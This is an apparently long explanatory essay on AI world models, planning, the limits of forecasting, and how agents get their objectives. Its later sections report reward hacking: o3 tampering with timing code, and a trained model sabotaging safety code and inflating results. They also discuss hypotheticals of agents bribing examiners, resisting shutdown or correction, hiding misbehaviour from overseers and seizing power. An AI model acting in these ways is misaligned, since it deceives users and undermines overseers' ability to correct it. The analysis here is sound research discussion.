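Meta's V-JEPA 2 uses a learned model to plan the movements of a real robot arm. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the planner receives a picture of the goal and samples 800 possible movements. For each one, it compares the features the model predicts with those of the goal picture. It keeps the closest matches, samples new movements near them and repeats this ten times. The robot then carries out the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again. In the reported speed comparison, the planner looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the arm by at most 13 cm.

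The researchers tested the arm in two laboratories absent from its training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. It moved a cup to a new place in 80% and a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained by imitation, moved the cup in 15% and the box in 10%. The percentages are uncertain with so few attempts, but the advantage over Octo in moving objects is too large to be mainly luck.

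For these longer tasks, the robot needed intermediate pictures as well as one of the final result. The researchers gave it one of the object in its grip and one of the object near its destination, so it never had to work out that it should fetch the cup first. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the performance of similar planners promising but limited. A more recent project, *RoboJEPA* (2026), keeps V-JEPA's visual network and trains larger predictors on recordings from several kinds of robot.

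*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared many world models by whether they helped an agent succeed. In simulated buildings and on a simulated robot arm, a policy proposed several plans, a world model generated images of each plan's outcome, and the agent carried out the plan that looked best. The agent then observed the actual result and planned again. The table gives the results for a policy based on a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images).

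| Task | Without a world model | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a partly hidden object | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Finding the place shown in a picture | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Answering questions about a building (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The first two gains are substantial, though the gain in identifying the hidden object doesn't come only from choosing better actions, because the agent also used the generated views to help identify it. The last gain could be chance, since it is 4 extra successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues think that contact between objects is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint.

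More computation improved the results of planning. When one model generated an average of 11 rollouts per attempt instead of 3, success at identifying objects rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. Weak policies also gained more than strong ones. A weaker policy for the robot arm improved from 24.0% to 44.7% with a world model, about the level the vision-language model reached without a world model. Lookahead therefore made up for a poor policy in that case, but didn't take the agent beyond what a better policy could do alone.

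Models that followed the requested movements closely were more useful than models that only produced attractive images. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the whole field. In *WorldArena* (2026), commercial video models scored highest on appearance, while models built for robots produced actions more consistent with the goal.

Language-model agents can look ahead in text. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict the results of actions in several text environments, including household tasks and an online shop. Before each action, the agent decides how many steps to imagine, from zero up to a fixed maximum. It then reads the imagined sequence and chooses what to do.

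In the simplest version, the agent receives no extra training. Using Qwen3-8B, it completed 41.4% of the household tasks, compared with 19.3% for ReAct, in which the same model reasons and acts without a separate world model. Some of that gain may come from extra information rather than lookahead, because the world model had learned from examples of these environments and the ReAct agent hadn't.

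A second version uses reinforcement learning to learn when to look ahead, with a small penalty for each imagined step. It completed 88.6% of the tasks, compared with 70.7% for an agent trained only to imitate experts. Without the reinforcement learning stage, the lookahead agent completed 71.4%, so it had to learn how to use its predictions before they helped much. Reinforcement learning may also have improved its choices in other ways, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from lookahead.

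Liu and colleagues varied the number of imagined steps and found that the agent succeeded most often with three. With more steps, the predictions became less accurate and the agent did worse, which is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' trade-off. For the untrained agent, small models trained on these environments were better world models than DeepSeek-V3.2, which is far larger.

### Giving an agent an exact simulator

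An agent might fail to benefit from lookahead because its model is poor or because it uses the model badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) separated these explanations by giving agents an exact simulator of the environment, where they could try any action before taking it for real. The study tested nine vision-language models on four tasks: crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a building, moving objects with a robot arm and playing Sokoban.

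Most of the models did worse with access to the simulator. GPT-4o's average success fell from 40% to 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 improved from 47% to 48%, though it used the simulator in only about a fifth of cases. Results were worse still when the instructions required agents to simulate their actions first. Agents often repeated the same actions, kept changing their plans or misread the simulation's results.

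This is strong evidence that an exact simulator doesn't automatically make an agent plan well, but weaker evidence about what agents could do with one. Qian and colleagues explained the simulator in the instructions but didn't train the agents to use it, whereas AlphaZero trained with its search from the first game. In the published procedure, each simulated action also used up one of the agent's limited turns, leaving fewer for real actions. GPT-5 did improve with the simulator on the two tasks most like board games, from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban.

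The study also tested only models from 2025 and earlier, and none from Anthropic or Google. Current agents may be better at deciding when to simulate. The gain that Liu and colleagues got from reinforcement learning suggests that agents can learn this skill.

### Planning again after every action

An agent that replans after every action doesn't need one accurate long plan. In one test of V-JEPA 2, the correct movement was 10 cm, but the model rated a movement of about 5 cm as best. If a robot replanned after each movement and covered half the remaining distance each time, it would be about 6 mm from its target after four movements.

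The robot can correct itself because its camera shows how far it still has to go and a short movement does no harm. If the purchasing agent signs a year's contract with the wrong supplier, it can plan again from the new situation, but it can't undo the contract. Replanning with the same faulty model can also repeat the mistake unless the agent learns from the result.

Replanning also doesn't show an agent when it must first move away from its goal. A robot that only tries to make each new scene look more like the goal picture may keep its hand near the destination instead of fetching the cup. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that moving an object without intermediate pictures requires longer plans, which are difficult because errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. A value function could rate holding the cup as progress, as AlphaZero's rates promising positions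 highly, but the robot would have to learn that function from practice.

### Avoiding what the model doesn't know

A planner can protect itself from model exploitation by avoiding plans whose outcomes are uncertain. One common method trains several models on the same data and scores each plan by

average predicted reward − λ × spread of the predictions,

where λ sets how cautious the planner is. Suppose five models score one plan at 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, and another at 2, 3, 11, 14 and 15. The second plan has the higher average, 9 against 8, but its standard deviation is 5.5 and the first plan's is 0.6. With λ = 1, the first plan wins by 7.4 to 3.5.

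This requires a model that can represent uncertainty. V-JEPA 2's predictor returns only one outcome for each action. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that predicts probabilities, but according to Wang and colleagues, only theory and toy experiments support it so far.

MuZero's policy network and Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play have a similar effect to the formula, since both keep the agent close to behaviour its model has seen. The same caution makes the agent less likely to choose brilliant new actions. A "Move 37" is by definition unusual, so a model will often have little data about it. MuZero can overcome this by trying unfamiliar moves in real games and retraining its model on the results. That is much harder for an agent whose experiments would cost money or put people at risk.

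Uncertainty penalties also miss errors that all the models share. Five models trained on records that include no factory closures may all predict confidently that the factory will stay open. *RiskZero*, a version of MuZero, addresses the related problem of avoiding rare but severe outcomes. It learns how rewards vary as well as their average, and it beat other risk-sensitive methods in its tests. But it can guard only against disasters to which its model assigns some probability.

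### Planning in larger steps

For long goals, the most promising approach is to plan in weeks or months instead of seconds. If a model that predicts one day at a time has a 1% chance per day of making an error that ruins the rest of the forecast, it has only a 2.5% chance of getting through a year without one. A model that predicts a month at a time could have a 10% chance of such an error per step and still have a 28% chance of getting through all 12 steps. Larger steps help as long as each one isn't too much harder to predict.

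Agents already work this way to some extent. *SIMA 2* describes a version in which a larger model, Gemini Pro, receives the recent video and periodically issues a new instruction, while SIMA 2 controls the mouse and keyboard. Together they built a campfire in a game by following a diagram. But the report gives no success rate for this setup, and Gemini Pro doesn't simulate different instructions and compare their outcomes.

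Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 also reached more distant goals through intermediate steps, but researchers supplied those steps. LeCun's design would have agents learn the steps themselves, but *VJEPA* points out that the design doesn't specify a training objective or a learning algorithm for this.

Language models may offer a shortcut, since their training data includes many plans that people wrote in large steps. The purchasing agent could easily propose finding a second supplier by March and renegotiating with the first in April. But to compare that plan with another, it would need to predict how the first supplier will react to hearing about the second.

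## How far ahead people and institutions can be predicted

Suppliers, customers and governments get harder to predict the further ahead an agent looks, and Barak and Edelman argued that trying to predict further ahead soon stops being worthwhile. Researchers can measure how soon this happens, and they have done so most thoroughly for the weather. Nobody can restart or fully observe the weather, but neural networks now simulate it very well.

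### Why a better start buys so little

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. A forecast that starts with an error δ will be wrong after a time t by about

δ · e^(λt),

where λ is the growth rate. The forecast stays useful until its error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, so the usable horizon is

t = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ).

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 a day. A forecaster who knows today's temperature to within 0.1 °C and can tolerate an error of 3.2 °C can forecast ten days ahead, because 0.1 doubled five times is 3.2. Measuring today's temperature a thousand times as accurately adds only ln(1000)/0.35, or about 20 days.

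Weather can be predicted only so far ahead, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to them. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that forecasters could predict individual cumulus clouds about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead. Reducing the starting errors would not extend these limits.

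*The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) shows how such a limit can arise. A weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes might forecast storms well for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model include smaller features, but errors in those features double twice as fast, so this adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the gains keep shrinking in this way, so the total never exceeds 14 days however small the boxes become.

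Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, tested the idea with a physics-based model on 12 real weather situations. They reduced the uncertainty about the starting conditions in steps, down to a thousandth of its current level. The horizon grew by only four to five days, nearly all from the first tenfold reduction. The simple formula, with errors doubling every two days, would have given a gain of about 7 days from the first tenfold reduction and 20 in total.

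### The best learned simulators of an open system

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing forecasts from a neural network, AIFS, in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5% to 15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based model for most quantities, up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, this gives up to one extra day of warning. AIFS is also much better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones, though it tends to underestimate their strength. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model can also give an extra day of warning.

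An extra day of forecasting can save lives, but it hasn't extended the forecast horizon very far. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a new network that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and is about as skilful as the physics-based model from the second week on. The network predicts a day at a time instead of six hours, so errors build up less. On 29 November 2026 it forecast that Christmas week would be about 1 °C milder than normal across most of Europe. ECMWF presents this as a shift in the odds, because most of the information in the starting conditions is lost after about two weeks.

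Averages over large areas and long periods can be predicted further ahead than local, short-term conditions. In the 2010s, ECMWF could already predict monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, months ahead. So how far ahead a system can be predicted depends on what the forecaster wants to know about it.

Researchers now dispute whether two weeks is a real limit on forecasting daily weather. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran Google DeepMind's GraphCast model, then repeatedly adjusted its starting conditions in hindsight to bring its forecast closer to the weather that followed. These adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of longer runs, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days.

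Nobody can forecast this way, since it requires knowing the later weather. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting conditions to another network, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They still think the results are easiest to explain if small-scale errors affect large weather patterns less than Lorenz believed.

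Learned models may be a poor way to settle this, because they barely represent the small-scale errors in question. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to training data that leave out small, fast processes, and argues that the omission is also one reason these models forecast so well. A network can learn the average effect of clouds on a storm without tracking each cloud and adding the errors that come with it. In a simplified artificial atmosphere, networks trained on every detail predicted the large-scale variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on those variables. Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Forecasts from the version that steps forward 24 hours at a time were useful for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the hourly version, whose errors grew more realistically. But the hourly version takes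 24 times as many steps, each of which can add error, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the artificial atmosphere.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer networks that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread realistically at large scales, but the networks did poorly at reproducing the fast early growth of errors at small scales. The study tested only one starting date.

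The weather results should make both sides of the argument about openness more careful. One early estimate was that learning to forecast from past weather alone would take 10³⁰ years of records, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that current models use about 40. A system that looks too complex to learn can therefore turn out to be learnable. But the same models have trouble predicting extremes unlike any in their data, as the purchasing agent's model did with factory closures.

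### Predicting a life

Data on people are less complete than data on the atmosphere, but some studies record nearly everything a social scientist might want. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest based on one such study, the Fragile Families Challenge. The study had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth and recorded thousands of facts about each. Contestants received the data up to age 9, along with the age 15 results for some of the families. For the other families, they had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job.

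The organizers scored predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. Of the 160 teams, the best scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Machine learning models that used thousands of variables predicted only slightly better than a simple statistical model that used four.

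The teams' errors depended much more on which family they were predicting than on which method they used. This suggests that the data lacked important events, such as an illness or a new teacher after age 9, and that a better algorithm would not have helped much. But the training set was small, at a few thousand families, and surveys taken every few years miss most of what happens in between. An agent that could read a supplier's emails and bank statements every day would know far more about the supplier than these teams knew about any family. Its records still would not include the events of the next six years.

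### Simulated people

Language models offer a different approach, because they are trained on a great deal of writing about how people think and can simulate a particular person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built agents from interviews with 1,052 people and asked each agent to answer questions as its person would. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that on the General Social Survey, an American questionnaire, the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their earlier answers, an agent at that level would match 68%.

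That is a strong result for attitudes, but a model can match many answers just by predicting what most people would say. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used 19 studies to test whether models can also predict how individuals differ. Its "digital twins" were language models that were each given detailed information about one person. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, but so were those of models given only the person's demographic details. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only about 0.2. The personal information raised this correlation, so it helped the twins predict individual differences, though not by much. A negotiator who knows what suppliers usually accept also needs to know how a particular supplier differs, and the twins mostly failed to predict differences of that kind.

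Groups are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether a small AI model could predict the direction in which groups would differ on opinion surveys. It was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 80.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions left out of its training, the small model misplaced about 4.5% of a group's answers on average. Using the national figure for every group would have misplaced 5.6%, so much of the model's accuracy came from country-level information. On entirely new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly more accurate than the small model.

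A planner needs to predict what its actions will change. Opinion surveys don't measure this, but survey experiments come closer. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 such experiments, most of which tested how a message or a piece of information changed people's answers. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. Other researchers have found that simulated people tend to exaggerate effects. An agent can still choose the best of five sales pitches if the effects are exaggerated, since it needs only the right ranking, but it can't reliably judge whether any of them is worth the money. People who read a message in a survey also have nothing at stake, unlike a supplier who is deciding whether to break a contract.

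### AI forecasters and superforecasters

Forecasting tournaments test predictions about institutions more directly, because they cover elections, prices, wars and laws. The human standard is the *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record in such tournaments. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that most comparisons use the combined forecast of a group of experts, and warns that an AI at this level still could not foresee the future with certainty.

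*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't have read the answers in training. It scores forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (forecast probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters beat every language model in the first results. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in October 2025 that superforecasters still led, with 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model.

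A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system that searches the news, makes several forecasts and combines them. It matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench. On a harder set of questions from busy prediction markets, it was less accurate than the market price, but the average of its forecast and the price was more accurate than the price alone. Models have improved a lot since then, so AI forecasters are now probably at least as good as superforecasters on questions of this kind.

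These questions are only partly relevant to a company, as some are about things like the ratings of professional chess players. Most also resolve within months, and even human experts forecast poorly over longer periods. Philip Tetlock studied political and economic experts and found that their accuracy fell toward chance about five years ahead. An AI could do better, but nobody can check a five-year forecast by today's models until 2031.

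Some facts about institutions are easy to predict much further ahead. A tax office will almost certainly demand a return in five years, and a country with fixed terms will hold its next election on schedule. Institutions publish rules partly so that people can plan around them. But a planner can get these predictions from a calendar, so better foresight would help it mainly with exceptions, such as a change in the tax rate.

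### Steering without a long forecast

An agent can often reach its goal without foreseeing how it will get there, by correcting its course along the way. The horizon formula also determines how often it needs to do this. The temperature in the first example could be that of a chemical reactor. An operator who measured and reset it at least every ten days could keep the error below 3.2 °C for years, even though nobody could forecast the uncorrected temperature two months ahead. Robots and game-playing programs benefit from replanning in the same way.

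Chaos can even make control easier, because small pushes have large effects. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed how to exploit this in *Controlling Chaos*. Their idea works in a standard model of an animal population, in which

next year's population = r · x · (1 − x),

where x is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum and r is a growth rate. When r is 3.9, the population jumps around chaotically, but a population of exactly 0.7436 would stay there. Any small deviation from that value grows by a factor of 1.9 each year, so an error of 0.001 ruins the balance within about ten years. A manager who finds the population at 0.7446 can raise r to 3.91 for one year, perhaps by putting out a little more food, and the population returns to 0.7436. The manager needs to predict only one year ahead. But the method needs a lever, which forecasters don't have for a hurricane, and it holds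 the system in a balance that already exists. It can't take the population anywhere the manager likes.

Plans can also be robust, meaning that they work reasonably well in many possible futures. Palmer describes aid agencies that used to send supplies only after a disaster but now send them in advance if the forecast probability passes a threshold. If early delivery costs $100,000 and saves $500,000 when a flood comes, it pays on average whenever the chance of a flood is above 20%, so the agency doesn't need to know whether the flood will happen. Similarly, the purchasing agent can pay a little more for a contract it can cancel with a month's notice, and then it needs to foresee the supplier's troubles only a month ahead.

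Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more general argument in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). If the chess champion Garry Kasparov plays an ordinary opponent, a spectator can't predict his moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he does. But the spectator can confidently predict that Kasparov will win, because he is trying to win and is good at it. A player who moved at random, with the same probabilities that the spectator assigns to Kasparov's moves, would be just as hard to predict but would probably lose. So being unable to predict how a very capable AI would reach its goal is no reason to think that it wouldn't reach it.

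The spectator can be confident because Kasparov has a strong record in a game where skill nearly always beats luck. Where luck matters more, a better player needs many rounds to be almost sure of coming out ahead. Someone with a 55% chance of winning each round has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 rounds and a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. An agent that trades thousands of times a day can therefore turn slightly better predictions into an almost certain profit, but an agent that makes one large acquisition can't.

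Feedback fails in a similar way when it comes too late. If errors double every two days and news of them takes ten days to arrive, each error is 32 times as large when the agent learns of it. The Fragile Families Challenge used outcomes measured at age 15, so someone who tried to improve them with a programme for nine-year-olds would have to wait six years to see whether it had worked. An agent can look for earlier signs, such as grades at age 10, but it then has to predict how well those signs forecast the outcomes at 15.

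The other people involved also adjust their plans. A supplier who learns that the purchasing agent is looking for a replacement may raise its prices or offer a discount, whereas a storm doesn't change course because someone has forecast it. Frequent correction helps both sides, so the agent gains an advantage only if it predicts or reacts better than the supplier. An attempt to seize power would combine most of these difficulties, since the agent could hardly rehearse it in the real world and a failure would put its opponents on guard. An accurate simulator would be most valuable for decisions like that, which the agent can't repeat or undo, but the agent would also have the fewest real outcomes to learn from when modeling them.

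## Where the agent's goal comes from

A world model only predicts what an action will lead to, so a planner also needs a goal, as LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss in *Learning Abstractions*. With an accurate simulator, the purchasing agent could predict that buying a rival would raise profits and close two factories, but it would still need a goal to decide whether to buy. The open world has no rules that set a goal, so an agent's goal has to come from its designers, its users or its training.

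An agent doesn't acquire a goal just by learning how the world works. Byrnes illustrates this in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) with a man queueing for ice cream. Anyone who watches him learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but this gives them a reason to queue only if they already want ice cream. Someone can also understand what other people want without wishing to help them, as when soldiers try to understand the people they are about to kill.

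Language models are a partial exception. They learn to predict text written by people with goals, and companies then use the predictions as the model's own words and actions. A predictor used this way can behave as though it shared the writers' goals. But these goals come from the people it imitates, and predicting weather or prices more accurately wouldn't add any.

### Four kinds of objective

A *coded reward* is a formula over things that a program can measure. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, list dozens of candidates, including profit, exam results and energy consumption. They favour such signals because a person who rates an action in advance can't reward a good idea that they fail to appreciate. But a formula counts only what it measures. Byrnes (2025) points out in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that an agent rewarded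 for the number of steps on its user's fitness tracker can do very well by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker.

A *learned reward model* is a network that learns from people's feedback to score outcomes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it. A reward model can capture qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as how helpful a summary is. But its scores are reliable only for outcomes similar to those in the training data, and a strong search will evaluate many that are different.

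A company can also state the goal in words and use a language model to evaluate which predicted outcome satisfies it. This avoids many crude misreadings, since the model will reject an outcome that involves kidnapping when the goal is "improve my fitness". But the model still makes errors, so a planner that compares enough outcomes may find some that the model overrates.

The fourth option is *human approval*, in which people rate what the agent has done or plans to do. People can notice problems that no formula covers, but an agent can earn approval by flattering or deceiving them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Flattery had earned more reward in training, so GPT-4o didn't need a simulator of its users to learn it.

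### How search makes mild goals extreme

Byrnes's argument that search is ruthless by default applies even to modest requests. Suppose an agent has to get its user through a Spanish exam. It predicts a 95% chance of success with good lessons, and 99% if it also bribes the examiner. If it considers only the chance of passing, it will pay the bribe. Byrnes suggests that with five years to prepare, it might copy itself and earn or steal as much money as possible, which could pay for tutors, research into language teaching or a larger bribe. It would also try to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would make success less likely.

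Designers might try to prevent this by giving the agent kinder motives. LeCun's 2022 paper suggests that the Intrinsic Cost, the hard-wired part of the cost module, could reward an agent for perceiving joy in nearby humans. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) describes how someone might build this. People would watch video from a robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful, in pain or praising the robot. The designers would train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze its weights.

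Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and gives them heroin until they thank it for continuing. The network might assign this scene the highest score for joy, praise and company, and the lowest for pain. The robot might also discover that adding a certain strange texture to a film of happy people produces an even higher score. Planners also exploit errors in their world models, but here the error is in the score, so the robot could go wrong even if it predicted the film perfectly.

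A planner usually judges distant outcomes by its learned value function instead of waiting for the actual reward, and the two can disagree in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would feel good. Some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward. An AI that edited its reward to suit its current values would be much harder to control, and by then it might be too late to correct it.

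This is a convincing account of what unlimited search would do with a flawed objective. It is weaker as a prediction about a particular agent, because an agent can choose the bribe only if it thinks of it and predicts the result well enough. Training can also make some plans unlikely to come up. Byrnes accepts that current language models get some of this protection from imitating people, who rarely bribe examiners, but he expects it to fade as companies train models more by rewarding success at tasks, whatever the method.

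### The replies from LeCun and from Silver and Sutton

LeCun agrees that objectives matter, and thinks designers should build them in explicitly. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, reproduces his reply to Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, who had proposed AI that makes predictions without any goal. LeCun says no system can do anything useful without an objective. He considers language models unsafe because they have no objectives and merely emulate people. He wants systems that can "do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", within safety guardrails.

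The lecture slides *World Models* (LeCun, 2026) show how guardrails would fit into the planning loop. A task cost measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, while guardrail costs apply to every predicted state along the way, so a plan that reaches the goal but injures someone in the process scores badly. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that LeCun considers submission to humans and empathy essential guardrails, along with many simpler ones such as not running people over.

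The design guarantees at most that the agent will choose plans with a low *predicted* guardrail cost. Whether these plans are safe depends on the prediction and the cost function. Designers can probably write a good rule against running people over, since it concerns positions and speeds. Empathy is much harder to specify, and Byrnes's heroin example shows how a learned score for it could fail.

Silver and Sutton propose to keep correcting the reward. A neural network would combine measurable signals to suit the user's request, such as heart rate, sleep and steps for "improve my fitness". The user's feedback would then adjust the combination. In their example, if an agent made too many paperclips, people would show concern and the reward would change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, and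 concede that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. They also expect real experiments to slow AI down, since a drug trial takes time no matter how intelligent its designer is.

Byrnes replies that adjusting the combination doesn't help if every available combination is dangerous under strong optimization. He also thinks correcting the reward after the agent misbehaves will eventually stop working. Today, if a boat in a video game earns points by going in circles, its programmers stop it and edit the reward. An agent that plans well enough in the real world would expect this and might hide what it was doing until they could no longer stop it.

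Whether correction works therefore depends partly on how well the agent predicts its overseers. As long as agents predict people poorly, people can notice problems and fix them, as Silver and Sutton expect. But an accurate model of its overseers would help an agent with a bad objective avoid correction. Although Byrnes hasn't shown that every combination of signals is dangerous, Silver and Sutton still need to explain why an agent would let people change a reward it was trying to maximize.

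### What happens when AI over-optimizes a reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model play the part of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers against a small model and checked the results with the large one. When they generated *n* answers and kept the one that the small model rated highest, the true score followed

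true score = d · (α − β · d),

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the language model's ordinary answers, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. For this method, d² is about ln(n) − 1 when n is large.

With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score is about 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, 1.00 for the best of 150, and 0.81 for the best of 10,000. Light optimization therefore helps, but heavy optimization undoes part of the gain. Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, allowed more optimization before the true score fell.

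Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that more capable agents often did worse on the true objective. In one of their simulations, an agent controlled some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of traffic. Larger networks learned to block the slip road, which kept the motorway moving while other drivers waited.

By 2025 this was happening in ordinary software tasks. METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks. When asked to make a program faster, for example, it tampered with the timing. In another set, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR thought the difference was mainly because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the first set. When METR asked o3 whether its cheating matched what the user wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten. It could predict the user's wishes correctly,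 but this didn't make it act on them.

A flawed reward can also affect behaviour on unrelated tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but much of the other misbehaviour disappeared. So an agent's wider goals can depend on what it learns about itself from a reward, as well as on what the reward measures.

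The problem has continued in 2026. For example, both agents in Owen and Bye's experiment knowingly inflated their results. Byrnes predicted in April 2025 that companies would soon correct dishonesty like o3's without any new ideas, so it has lasted longer than even he expected. But more capable models didn't cheat more often in AISI's cyber tests, which is evidence against the idea that stronger optimization always means more cheating. Training against cheating may have offset some of the effect of greater ability, though.

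### When better foresight helps and when it hurts

Suppose the purchasing agent's only objective is to save money this year. An ordinary contract with a small supplier saves $50,000. The agent could instead demand a price below the supplier's costs. If the supplier accepts, this saves $200,000, and if it refuses, finding a replacement costs $20,000. The supplier has few other customers, so the actual chance that it will accept is 90%. The demand also has an 80% chance of bankrupting the supplier next year, which would put its employees out of work and cost the purchasing company $500,000.

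The company could leave the objective as it is or subtract the expected loss due to bankruptcy. The table shows what the agent would do under each objective, given different predictions.

| Objective | What the model predicts about the demand | Score of the demand | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's savings | 20% chance of acceptance | $24,000 | Ordinary contract |
| This year's savings | 90% chance of acceptance | $178,000 | Demand |
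| Savings minus bankruptcy losses | 90% chance of acceptance, 5% of bankruptcy | $153,000 | Demand |
| Savings minus bankruptcy losses | 90% chance of acceptance, 80% of bankruptcy | −$222,000 | Ordinary contract |

With the flawed objective, the inaccurate model protects the supplier because it makes the agent underestimate its bargaining power. A more accurate model removes that protection. Once the objective includes bankruptcy, a more accurate model makes the agent safer because the agent can predict a harm it would otherwise miss. LeCun's guardrails would benefit from a more accurate model in the same way.

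In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) argues that agents with world models are better at exploiting flawed rewards because they can simulate the consequences of their own actions. The paper's experiments mostly concern a different danger, attackers tampering with the model's inputs. Parmar also mentions SafeDreamer, a version of DreamerV3 that limits predicted harm while it pursues reward. A world model could plausibly help an agent either exploit a flawed reward or limit harm, and in the example the objective determines which one occurs.

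### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding the problem by building AI that doesn't pursue goals in the world. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain its data, and a second part that answers questions using those theories. The system is meant to give honest probabilities without trying to influence what happens. It could help researchers understand a disease, or estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm.

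To estimate the danger of an action, it averages over theories:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | action, theory).

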